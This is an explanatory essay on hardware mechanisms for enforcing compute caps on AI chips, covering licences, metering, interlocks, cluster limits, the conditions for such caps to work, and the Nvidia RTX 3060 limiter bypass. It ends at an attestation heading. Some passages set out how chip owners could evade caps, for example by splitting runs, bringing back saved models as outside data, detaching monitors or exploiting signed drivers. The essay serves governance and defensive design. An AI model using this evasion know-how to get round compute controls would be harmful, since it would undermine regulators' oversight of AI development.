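# Hardware security and tamper evidence for compute caps on AI chips

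## What a compute cap is and how a chip could enforce one

A compute cap is a fixed limit on the work that artificial intelligence (AI) chips may do. It can restrict how many operations the chips perform, how many chips work together, or where and under what licence they run. "Compute" means processing power. Legislators have already tied legal duties to amounts of compute, and they rely on developers to report those amounts. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed that the chips themselves count the compute they use and, where a rule requires it, stop working.

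Even when a rule built into hardware is exact, people outside the building may not be sure that the installed device applies it, to true inputs, on the right chips. Security engineers have several partial remedies: attestation, in which a device signs a statement of its identity and the code it has loaded; enclosures that resist, record or react to opening; inspection; and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of a design satisfies a specification. How well each one protects a mechanism on or near the chip depends a good deal on the mechanism.

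### Operations, clusters and legal thresholds

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. One step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the number of operations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number of operations a chip or group of chips performs per second. A cap can therefore limit either the size of a training run, in FLOP, or the speed of the hardware, in FLOPS.

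Regulators care about training compute because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it to direct tests of dangerous capabilities, which can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. They concede the main objection, which is that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability requires, so any fixed number has to be revised over time.

No single AI chip could train a leading model in a useful time, so developers connect many chips into clusters. By 2025 a cluster could include more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that an H100 exchanges about 3 trillion bytes a second with its own memory, 900 billion over NVLink (Nvidia's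 direct link between neighbouring chips) and 128 billion over PCIe (the standard connection that leads to the wider network). A limit on any of these rates limits how well many chips can work together.

Suppose 10,000 accelerators each average 4×10^14 FLOP per second, including time spent waiting for data. Together they perform 4×10^18 FLOP per second, so they need 10^25 ÷ (4×10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP.

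The total in this example comes from European law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it then requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. This is a threshold rather than a cap, because developers may exceed it if they take on these duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 operations, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing before release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed all three approaches in April 2026 and found that they depend on figures developers report about themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

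Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer with its own data centre, which could say it uses 80% of its compute to serve users and 20% for training, while using the entire facility for one training run. The electricity bill would look the same either way.

### Four kinds of cap

The most direct cap is a limit on the number of operations each chip may perform. If that limit is 10^21 FLOP, the 10,000-chip cluster in the example stops on day 29, after 10^25 FLOP in total. But 100,000 chips could reach the same total in about three days, with each using only a tenth of its limit. A per-chip limit therefore doesn't cap a training run unless something adds up the operations across chips, which is harder than counting them on one chip.

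A limit on the number of connected chips, or on the bandwidth between them, slows large runs. If the same developer were limited to clusters of 1,000 chips, the run would take 289 days instead of 29. This kind of cap doesn't require counting operations, but it assumes that separate clusters cannot usefully cooperate.

A chip that needs an expiring licence to operate stops or slows by default unless the licence is renewed. Each chip in the example performs about 3.5×10^19 FLOP a day, so a regulator could issue licences for that amount and halt the chips within about a day of work by not renewing them. A regulator can also use licences to enforce other rules, by making renewal conditional on evidence about how the owner has used the chips.

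A restriction on place lets a chip run only in approved locations. The chip has to prove where it is, for instance by answering timed challenges from servers at known positions. The main motive so far is export control, since smugglers can divert accelerators after a lawful sale. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, US congressman Bill Foster (2025) proposed combining circuitry that proves a chip's location with licences that expire.

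### Keys, signatures and the code inside a chip

All the designs below use a few standard tools of computer security. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's own components, as opposed to the software a customer loads. An accelerator contains a lot of it. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has between 10 and 40 small processors for tasks such as chip management and security.

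A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. So two parties can confirm that they hold the same file by comparing a few dozen characters.

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares. To sign a message, the owner combines its hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message and the signer. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true, because a device can produce a valid signature for a false measurement.

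Under a compute cap, a chip may need to check a regulator's signatures and sign reports of its own, and these tasks require different physical protection. To check signatures, the chip needs only the regulator's public key. An attacker gains nothing by reading that key, but one who replaced it with their own could make the chip accept forged signatures. To sign reports, the chip must hold a private key, and anyone who extracts it can issue reports in the chip's name. Engineers call the small part of a device that guards such a key the root of trust, because every other security claim about the device depends on it.

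With secure boot, a device checks at power-on that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and it does not start if the check fails. With rollback protection, the device also compares the firmware's version number with a value in protected memory and rejects older versions, so the owner cannot return to one with a known flaw. Many commercial chips have both features. Several proposals start from firmware because these features prevent a chip's owner from rewriting it as freely as software.

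### Counters and offline licences

Ansari notes that the H100 already has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. A manufacturer could add logic that halts the chip when a counter reaches a set maximum. This is the cheapest way to enforce a budget of operations and, in Ansari's assessment, the weakest against anyone who wants to evade it. The designers built these counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them. They suit cases where the data-centre operator is cooperative and the regulator mainly wants better data.

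Offline licensing, which researchers at the American policy institute RAND proposed in 2024, uses such a counter to enforce a limit. It is "offline" because the licence can arrive on a storage device, so the chip needs no live connection. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The regulator writes and signs a licence that contains an amount of work, a serial number and the identity number of one chip. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot modify. It then checks that the identity number is its own, which stops the owner from using one licence on many chips. It also checks that the serial number is newer than the last one it accepted, so the owner cannot reuse a licence. If the licence passes these checks, the meter starts to deduct the chip's work from the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the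 throttle shuts the chip off or slows it down.

The meter could count uses of the arithmetic units, bytes moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor). Arithmetic and memory counts give more information about the kind of work than energy and clock cycles, which only show how heavily the chip is used. James Petrie, an independent researcher behind several of these designs, has nevertheless argued for clock cycles because they are easy to track, hard to tamper with and roughly proportional to the operations in a training run. O'Gara and colleagues see some value in metering several quantities at once, because an attacker would then have to falsify them all consistently.

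Licensing of this sort has commercial precedents. Under Intel On Demand, customers must buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor they already own. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, cites the iPhone, whose hardware blocks the installation of unauthorised applications. But these systems protect a company's revenue or platform, usually against customers who want to pay less. The report cautions that commercial versions do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

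*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, potentially within a year, to chips that already have certain fairly common security features. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that estimate but rate the firmware version's tamper resistance as low. CNAS's more ambitious architecture puts a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module stops the chip from operating unless its firmware, and its licence where a rule requires one, are valid and up to date.

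### Licence checks spread across the die

If a single module enforces the cap, an attacker has to defeat only that module. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing it with thousands of small, independent "security blocks" spread over the die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential function nearby. The simplest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. If enough of these switches stop working, the chip's results become useless.

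At power-on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, from electrical noise in a tiny circuit. The chip collects the nonces and the owner passes them to the authorising body, which signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back. Each block checks the signature on its licence against a public key built into its physical wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, and each authorised operation subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the function it controls.

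The nonce plays the same role as the serial number in offline licensing. An old licence doesn't work because it was issued for an old nonce, and Petrie puts the chance of an accidental match between 128-bit random numbers at around 10^-25. The scheme is a dead man's switch, since the chip turns off if nobody renews its licence. Petrie prefers this to a remote "off" command because nobody can reliably deliver a command to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

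The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors each, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but here they would need to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the functions those blocks control, and then repeat the work on the next chip. The main design also stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract.

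This kind of redundancy protects much better against physical edits than against a class break, in which one flaw or leaked secret defeats every device of the same design at once. Ten thousand identical blocks share any weakness in their signature scheme, and anyone who stole the authorising body's private key could license every chip that accepts it. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on one chip, including some that use no public-key cryptography, and having several independent parties jointly hold the authorising key, with different keys for different batches of chips. Ansari also objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface with no common barrier around them. Petrie lists secure enclosures among his countermeasures, so redundant blocks and a shared barrier are compatible.

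The larger limitation is that a block has no information about which model the chip is training or which other chips are taking part. It counts its own operations and checks a licence, which is enough to enforce an expiring licence or a per-chip budget, but not a cap on a training run.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

Enforcing rules about whole training runs requires a component with access to more information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each accelerator, or a small group of them, with a guarantee processor, a small, auditable processor that monitors what the accelerator does and checks it against a rule. A secure enclosure surrounds both. The scheme is usually called "flexHEG", and it is flexible because its rules can be updated. In one configuration, the processor would accept a new rule only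 if a set number of authorised parties had signed it, so that no single government could tighten or loosen the limits. It could also block the accelerator unless the owner installed a firmware update at fixed intervals, such as every three months.

In its simplest form, the guarantee processor only measures the accelerator's activity. Petrie and Aarne list the possible inputs: the contents of the accelerator's memory, the instructions it receives, traffic to other chips, existing performance counters, and power consumption, which an early prototype records. The processor compares these readings with the rule and signs a certificate that the accelerator complied. The owner can show the certificate to a regulator without revealing code or data. This privacy is most of the appeal, because a developer that would never let a rival state's inspectors examine its training software might give them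 a signed statement of whether it complied.

A measuring device that plugs into a spare PCIe slot reads memory through several other components, and a sophisticated owner might control any of them and falsify the readings. A passive monitor also cannot stop a computation. It can withhold a certificate, but this penalizes the owner only if someone responds to the missing certificate.

Petrie and Aarne therefore describe a stronger form, the interlock, which sits on the main data path. All data and instructions enter the accelerator through it, so it can both monitor the flow and cut it off. The interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box. The verifier (the party that needs convincing) has to understand the traffic across one boundary, but doesn't need the manufacturer's proprietary account of what happens inside.

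Encryption extends the interlock's control to the cluster. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor checks this plan for the devices it will send to, then requests permission and those devices' public keys from an outside authority. It creates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends the key to the approved recipients, encrypted so that only they can recover it. A chip that is not on the list cannot decrypt the data, even if it is physically plugged into the network. The authority also learns the cluster's size before the job begins. In a decentralised variant, each processor looks up the public keys in a local table, and the authority does not learn the cluster's size.

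All this reduces performance. Petrie and Aarne make an order-of-magnitude estimate for an H100, assuming about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. Covering all PCIe traffic would take the equivalent of 0.5% of the chip's computing power, all NVLink traffic about 3%, and all traffic to memory about 11%. An interlock closer to the arithmetic can observe more of the chip's activity but has more data to process. Ansari calls the overhead of mediating every input and output an open engineering question. The estimate does not really settle it, because it covers encryption but not delay.

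For the near term, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. It is replaceable, it already handles encryption at high speed, and Amazon uses its own version as a security boundary between customers. However, it cannot monitor all the data passing between chips, because neighbouring chips can exchange data over direct links that bypass it.

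### Fixed sets and adjustable limits on connection

A cap on cluster size does not require analyzing the workload. The other RAND proposal of 2024, the "fixed set", groups accelerators into a pod at the outset. Chips in a pod communicate at full speed, but the connection out of the pod has too little bandwidth to make combining several pods for one large training run practical. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a hardware root of trust could secure this arrangement. The chips would check for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and would stop working if they found any.

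They also propose a looser version with an adjustable cap. Each chip carries a cryptographic identity and authenticates its neighbours before exchanging data. It accepts only as many partners as its current limit allows, and only a regulator or another trusted body can authorise a higher limit. An owner with permission for larger jobs could then raise the limit without new hardware. This requires an update channel, which attackers will try to use themselves. Fixed sets are hard to maintain because accelerators break. Operators of clusters with thousands of chips replace parts all the time, and a pod that shuts down when its membership changes also shuts down when a technician swaps a dead chip.

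It is also unclear which component should enforce the limit. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the cluster's operator controls it. Chips and network switches are harder to alter, but each can detect only the devices directly connected to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest solving this with encrypted connections and a regulator that controls the supply of keys, a scheme close to the interlock.

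The more serious doubt is whether large training runs need fast connections. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate. Legitimate research is also reducing the need for fast connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 work from Google DeepMind that trained models across distributed hardware with a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required and got comparable results. They conclude that regulators should use fixed sets only together with mechanisms that track total compute over time. That seems right on this evidence, since a cap on connections that tightly limits one generation of training methods may hardly constrain the next.

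### Counting across many chips

The 100,000 chips can each stay below their individual limits and still exceed a cap on the whole training run. Enforcing that cap requires adding up the work of every chip that contributed to the model, and the obvious way of doing this gives the wrong total.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends chip B its result and the running total. Chip B performs another 1,000 FLOP and returns its own result with the new total, 3,000. If chip A then adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it records 5,000, although the two chips together have performed only 3,000. In real training, chips exchange intermediate results continually, and the error would compound with each exchange.

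Petrie and Aarne solve this by keeping a separate entry for every source. Each interlock maintains a log, and the procedure runs as follows.

1. At the start the operator switches every accelerator off and on again, long enough to clear its memory. Each interlock gives itself a fresh session number and sets its own entry to zero.
2. As the accelerator works, the interlock raises its own entry by the number of operations performed.
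3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches the entire log.
4. The receiving interlock merges the logs. It adds any source it has not seen before, and for a source already on its list it keeps the higher of the two values.

In the example, chip A's log reads "A: 2,000". Chip B receives it, adds an entry for its own work and returns "A: 2,000; B: 1,000". Chip A already has its own entry, so it adds only the one for B. The total is 3,000, however often the chips exchange the same data.

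The sum on any chip is the largest number of operations that could have influenced the data there. It tends to be too high because it counts everything a contributing chip did in the session, whether or not that work fed into the result. But Petrie and Aarne note that it may leave out work towards messages a chip never sends, such as discarded attempts at generating training examples. Each log entry needs about 28 bytes for the session number and the count, so a log of a million accelerators takes up some 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

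Data from outside the cluster makes a cap harder to enforce, because a developer could train up to the limit, save the half-finished model, and bring it back as "external data" for a new run whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences, both of which require the interlock to log a hash of all incoming data. An auditor who has examined the same data can later confirm that the hash belongs to, for example, a collection of human-written text. Alternatively, the rule can require proof that the data existed some months before. They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Small amounts of unexplained data could be allowed through as long as the log kept a running total.

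The scheme assumes that each interlock has a correct figure for the operations on its own accelerator, whether from performance counters, the instructions or an estimate based on power. Merging the logs adds these figures correctly, but the total will be wrong if the figures are wrong. The scheme also covers only chips that have an interlock. Even one accelerator in the cluster without an interlock would have to be treated as an outside source, which would entail hashing and delay.

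### Where to put the control

Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put such a mechanism. The choice affects how long it would take to become available and how much an owner with tools could interfere with it.

| Placement | What changes | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | New circuits on the accelerator's die or circuit board | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips drop out of frontier use | Depends on the chip designer; cannot reach chips already sold |
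| Retrofit | An extra or replacement part, such as a network controller | Shorter, but with no published estimate | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| Firmware | New signed code for processors already on the chip | Potentially within a year on suitable chips | Only as strong as the chip's existing protections |
| Software | Monitoring code on the server's main processor | Shortest | The owner can run something else |

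Software can already produce evidence about a training run using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. Hardware keys sign a record of what the machine loaded, and an auditor compares the record with the developer's logs. This makes it harder for the developer to falsify its account of a declared run. It doesn't cover runs outside the monitored software, so it supports verification but cannot enforce a cap by itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining it with firmware licensing, so that the regulator renews a chip's licence only after receiving satisfactory evidence of how the owner used the chip. This would allow limited enforcement without new hardware.

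Firmware changes require the manufacturer's cooperation, since secure boot rejects code that the manufacturer has not signed. Retrofitting hardware reduces that dependence. An outside party could build a network controller with an interlock and install it in existing servers, or in those of a country that cannot buy the newest chips. However, someone may be able to remove a component added after manufacture, so the enclosure around it has to guard against removal.

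Building the mechanism into the chip itself offers the best security but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne give a rough guess of one to four years to add it to all leading accelerator designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the time between the launch of a new generation of chips and the point where the old one is no longer useful for frontier development, based on data on installed Nvidia chips from the research group Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts serious work. The second interval would be longer if the growth of deployed compute slowed, because old chips would make up a larger share of the total for longer. CNAS separately estimated that the development stage alone would take 18 months to four years.

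Commercial pressure could increase these figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that when the same chip runs the workload and verifies it, tighter security can mean delaying, replacing or re-sourcing the whole chip, which its manufacturer strongly wants to avoid. The paper therefore considers verification hardware separate from the accelerator, so that each can follow its own schedule.

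Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. Integrated hardware cannot meet that date. They estimate that if a manufacturer began developing it in October 2026, its older chips would fall out of frontier use between mid-2030 and late summer 2034. Every accelerator it sold before the new design shipped would lack the control.

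## Implementation uncertainty and its parts

A compute cap can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Suppose a chip must halt when its counter reaches 10^21 operations. If the counter misses half of the chip's work, the chip will apply the rule correctly to a wrong count and perform 2×10^21 operations before it halts.

Implementation uncertainty is doubt about whether a built and installed device applies its rule as written. The device may differ from its description, its inputs may be false, or somebody may have moved it so that it no longer controls the right chip. The amount of doubt depends on who is assessing the device. A manufacturer that designed the chip and ran the factory may have very little, while a foreign government looking at the same chip has a great deal.

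A control can also fail by stopping a chip that its owner is entitled to use. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use his off-switch's security blocks against legitimate work. He also notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys used to issue licences, the chips would be permanently disabled. A verifier worries mostly about chips that escape the cap, but an owner deciding whether to accept the control has to consider both kinds of failure.

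### Doubt about the rule itself

Even if every chip enforces a cap flawlessly, the cap might not limit anything dangerous. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.1×10^24 in two years, and a cap of 10^25 on training runs would no longer prevent it.

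A cap might slow this trend, since researchers need compute to develop better algorithms. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined 36 improvements in training methods used in two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each. Limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations to develop, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

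Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, so the true amounts of compute were higher, though researchers under a cap would also use compute more sparingly. The data cover only the first stage of training, in open models. They are still the best available evidence against assuming that a cap will slow algorithmic progress enough to stay useful.

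Developers can also arrange their work to stay under a threshold. Ansari cites a calculation that training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8×10^23 FLOP, could in theory have been passed off as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more compute when it answers questions, which a cap on training does not count. Better enclosures or proofs of the chip's design would not prevent either practice, so legislators would have to change the rule.

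*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that technical thresholds are always imperfect but defends them as workable. Its main example is the American definition of export-controlled AI chips, which companies could legally get around before October 2023. An update that month appears to have covered the relevant chips, but widespread smuggling then replaced the legal workarounds, so the problem moved from the rule to its implementation. The paper also argues that whoever has more compute will very likely keep the more capable models, even as algorithms improve for everyone.

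The boundary between the two kinds of doubt depends on what the rule says. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that a developer can still split up a large run even if the cap on each chip is tamper-proof. If the law limits each chip, the developer has complied and the law is at fault. But it is an implementation failure if the law limits the whole training run and engineers turned that into a limit per chip, because the device does not apply the rule as written.

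### Six conditions

A cap works on an installed chip only if all of the following are true.

1. Specification: the exact statement of what the device must do captures the rule.
2. Design: the circuits and code implement the specification.
3. Manufacture: the chip that left the factory matches the design.
4. Firmware: the chip is running the approved version.
5. Inputs: the counts, times, locations and licences that the device receives are true.
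6. Coverage: the control still governs the chip it is supposed to govern.

A small error in a specification can make a cap worthless even if engineers implement it flawlessly. Petrie's off-switch sets its allowance to zero at every power-on, so an owner gains nothing by restarting the chip. If the specification instead had the chip count operations used and reset that count at power-on, every restart would give the owner a new allowance.

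Even if the specification is correct, the design may leave a gap, such as arithmetic circuits that no meter covers. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that every path for computation and data passes through several security blocks. Flaws in the approved firmware also count as design flaws, because the chip is running the code it should.

Part of the uncertainty comes from who makes the chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state subject to verification may help design and produce the verification hardware, and so have a chance to introduce subtle weaknesses. They consider these very difficult to rule out.

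Inputs include licences as well as measurements, and a licence signed with a stolen key is a false input even though it passes every check. Coverage fails when an owner detaches a monitor from its accelerator or uses an undeclared device to connect two clusters that are supposed to be separate.

The order matters because each condition is of little use unless the earlier ones hold. For example, confirming that a chip runs the approved firmware provides little assurance if the factory added a hidden circuit that bypasses the firmware.

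Each of the main techniques supports only some of the conditions and relies on something else being in order already.

| Technique | Conditions it bears on | What must already hold |
|---|---|---|
| Public review and adversarial testing of the rule's logic | Specification | Reviewers think of the cases an owner will try |
| Formal verification | Design | The specification is right |
| Scans of randomly chosen chips | Manufacture | The sample is representative, and the design is available for comparison |
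| Secure boot and attestation | Firmware | The chip is genuine and its keys are safe |
| Comparison of independent measurements | Inputs | An attacker cannot falsify them all consistently |
| Secure enclosure | Coverage; also firmware and inputs, by keeping tools away from the circuits | The right chip was inside when the enclosure was closed |
| Seals, inspection and location checks | Coverage | Inspectors can find and recognise the device |

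### Why the weakest condition dominates

The chance that a cap works is the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Using the first letter of each condition, and reading the vertical bar as "given":

P(cap works) = P(S) × P(D|S) × P(M|S,D) × P(F|S,D,M) × P(I|S,D,M,F) × P(C|S,D,M,F,I)

This is exact and doesn't require the conditions to be independent of one another, because each factor already takes the earlier ones into account.

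Suppose, using invented numbers, that a verifier is 95% confident in each of five conditions but only 60% confident in coverage, because inspectors rarely visit. The product is 0.95^5 × 0.6, or about 0.46. Two improvements that both look promising can change this product by quite different amounts, depending on which conditions they strengthen.

| Change | Chance that the cap works |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
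| Raise design from 0.95 to 0.999 | 0.49 |
| Raise coverage from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.70 |

An elaborate proof of the design adds between two and three percentage points, while more frequent inspections add more than twenty. Even if all five of the stronger conditions were certain, the total could not exceed 0.6.

A backup control that worked independently and also had a 46% chance of success would raise the chance that at least one control worked to 71%, about as high as fixing the weak condition would. But two controls from the same manufacturer, inside the same enclosure, are unlikely to be independent.

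Nobody can yet put measured values into the formula. Ansari classifies on-chip compute counting as still needing research and development, so there is no performance data from deployed devices. The probabilities are degrees of confidence, and two governments could reasonably disagree about them.

### Independent failures and class breaks

The number of chips that escape the cap depends on more than each chip's probability of escaping. Suppose 100,000 chips each have a 1% chance of escaping, independently of the others. On average 1,000 will escape, and the actual number will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. At the speed in the earlier example, 1,000 chips would take 289 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

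Suppose instead that the only risk is a 1% chance of a class break, which would free all 100,000 chips at once. The average number of freed chips is still 1,000, but if the break happened, the chips could together perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A regulator who looked only at the average would treat these two situations as the same.

In *Class Breaks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) illustrates the difference with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock doesn't open the next. An attacker who finds a design flaw in the electronic locks common in hotels can make a card that opens every door, and can then give the method to people with no skill. He compares the first kind of risk to burglaries and house fires, which affect different homes over the course of a year, and the second to floods and earthquakes, which affect the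 whole neighbourhood or nobody.

Some of the six conditions are much more exposed to class breaks than others. Chips of the same model share a specification and design, and usually accept firmware signed with the same key, so a flaw in any of these can affect all of them. Coverage tends to fail chip by chip, because somebody has to move or refit each device. Manufacture can fail on individual chips or on many at once. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, and considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat because it can spread a hidden weakness across a whole production run.

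The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing a model's data might require compromising only one device, while getting around a licensing rule might require modifying thousands or millions. A control that fails on a few chips can therefore still be a good compute cap, provided the failure doesn't spread.

Petrie's proposal to give different batches of chips different authorising keys limits the damage from a theft but makes a theft more likely. Suppose the 100,000 chips come in ten batches, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen. The average loss is 1,000 chips, the same as with a single key at the same risk, and each theft frees 10,000 chips instead of 100,000. But the chance of at least one theft rises from 1% to nearly 10%, and 10,000 chips are enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. With a hundred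 batches, each theft would free only 1,000 chips, but the chance of at least one would be 63%. These figures assume that the keys are stored separately. If one office keeps them all together, a single burglary could still cause a class break, freeing all 100,000 chips.

### Why failure rates don't describe attackers

Operators of large clusters know a lot about how often their hardware fails. Petrie and Aarne recount that Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Someone planning a similar run could reasonably prepare for eight or nine interruptions a day. This forecast is useful because chips wear out for physical reasons, regardless of anyone's intentions.

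Engineers cannot reliably measure the security of a cap in the same way, by testing many devices and counting the failures, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose a control fails on one input in a trillion. A million random tests would almost certainly miss the flaw, and engineers would record a failure rate of zero. An attacker who knew the right input could use it every time. Schneier makes the same point by contrasting attackers, who study the defences first, with floods, which do not change course to do those defences the most damage.

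If nobody has defeated a control in five years, the control may be strong, or nobody may have had a reason to try. The incentive to defeat it could change suddenly if a government tightened the cap or a rival announced a breakthrough.

Test results are even less informative when the party under test controls the device. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed. Testing more cars would not have made the pass rate a reliable guide to emissions on the road.

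The illustrative probabilities above have the same limitation. If coverage is the weakest condition, a capable adversary will concentrate on it, and the original 60% will be too optimistic. If inspectors then strengthen coverage, the adversary will look for the next weakest condition. A more useful security claim specifies an opponent and an objective. Petrie's claim, for example, is that the off-switch should prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, primarily by a covert non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion. This claim may be wrong, but other engineers can check it by looking for cheaper attacks, which they cannot do with a failure rate from random tests.

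### A cap that Nvidia sold

On 25 February 2021 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card with a limit on mining Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency. Miners earn coins by having computers repeat a hash calculation enormous numbers of times. Graphics cards do this well, and miners were buying cards that gamers wanted. The limit was in the card's driver, the software through which a computer operates the card. According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the driver would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by around 50%.

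The restriction relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the card), according to a description quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. The system checked signatures on the driver and the BIOS, so a miner could not simply write a driver without the limit.

Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia itself distributed such a driver, a development version sent to software developers and members of Microsoft's test programme for Windows. Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at Nvidia, told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). This code removed the limiter on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver from its site.

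Withdrawing the driver could not undo its release. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the cards accepted the driver because it carried a legitimate Nvidia signature. The driver had no expiry date, and people could share copies indefinitely. The damage was somewhat limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the other checks for mining still worked. Smith estimated that an unrestricted card could earn around $5 a day in profit.

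The firmware condition failed, taking firmware broadly to include the driver. Removing the limit did not require an attacker to break the cryptography or open a card. The card could check whether Nvidia had signed the code, but not whether Nvidia had meant to release it. The failure was also a class break, since one file removed the limit on any RTX 3060 in an affected configuration. Failure rates measured on individual cards would not have predicted it.

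The limiter was a consumer restriction enforced largely in software, so the episode is weak evidence about how well a dedicated circuit in a data-centre chip would resist tampering. It is stronger evidence about the risk from updates, because any cap that accepts new signed code depends on the people who sign it. Requiring several parties to approve each update, as some guarantee-processor designs do, would help only if each party tested the code before signing.

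In May 2021 Nvidia extended its Ethereum mining limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* reported that the new cards' BIOS required a minimum driver version, which blocked older drivers that lacked the limit. This requirement does not by itself block a faulty newer driver that Nvidia has signed. The change also could not affect cards of these models that customers already owned. Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling made clear in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that those cards kept their full mining speed.

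## Attestation: proving what a chip is and what it runs

A manufacturer can write a compute cap into a chip's firmware, but a remote regulator cannot see whether the chip loaded that firmware or an older version without the cap. Attestation reduces this uncertainty. The chip signs a report of what it loaded, and the regulator checks the report against records it already has.

Suppose version 12 of a GPU's firmware contains a counter that halts the chip at 10^21 FLOP, and version 11 has no counter. A regulator wants to know which version a particular chip is running.

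### One attestation from start to finish

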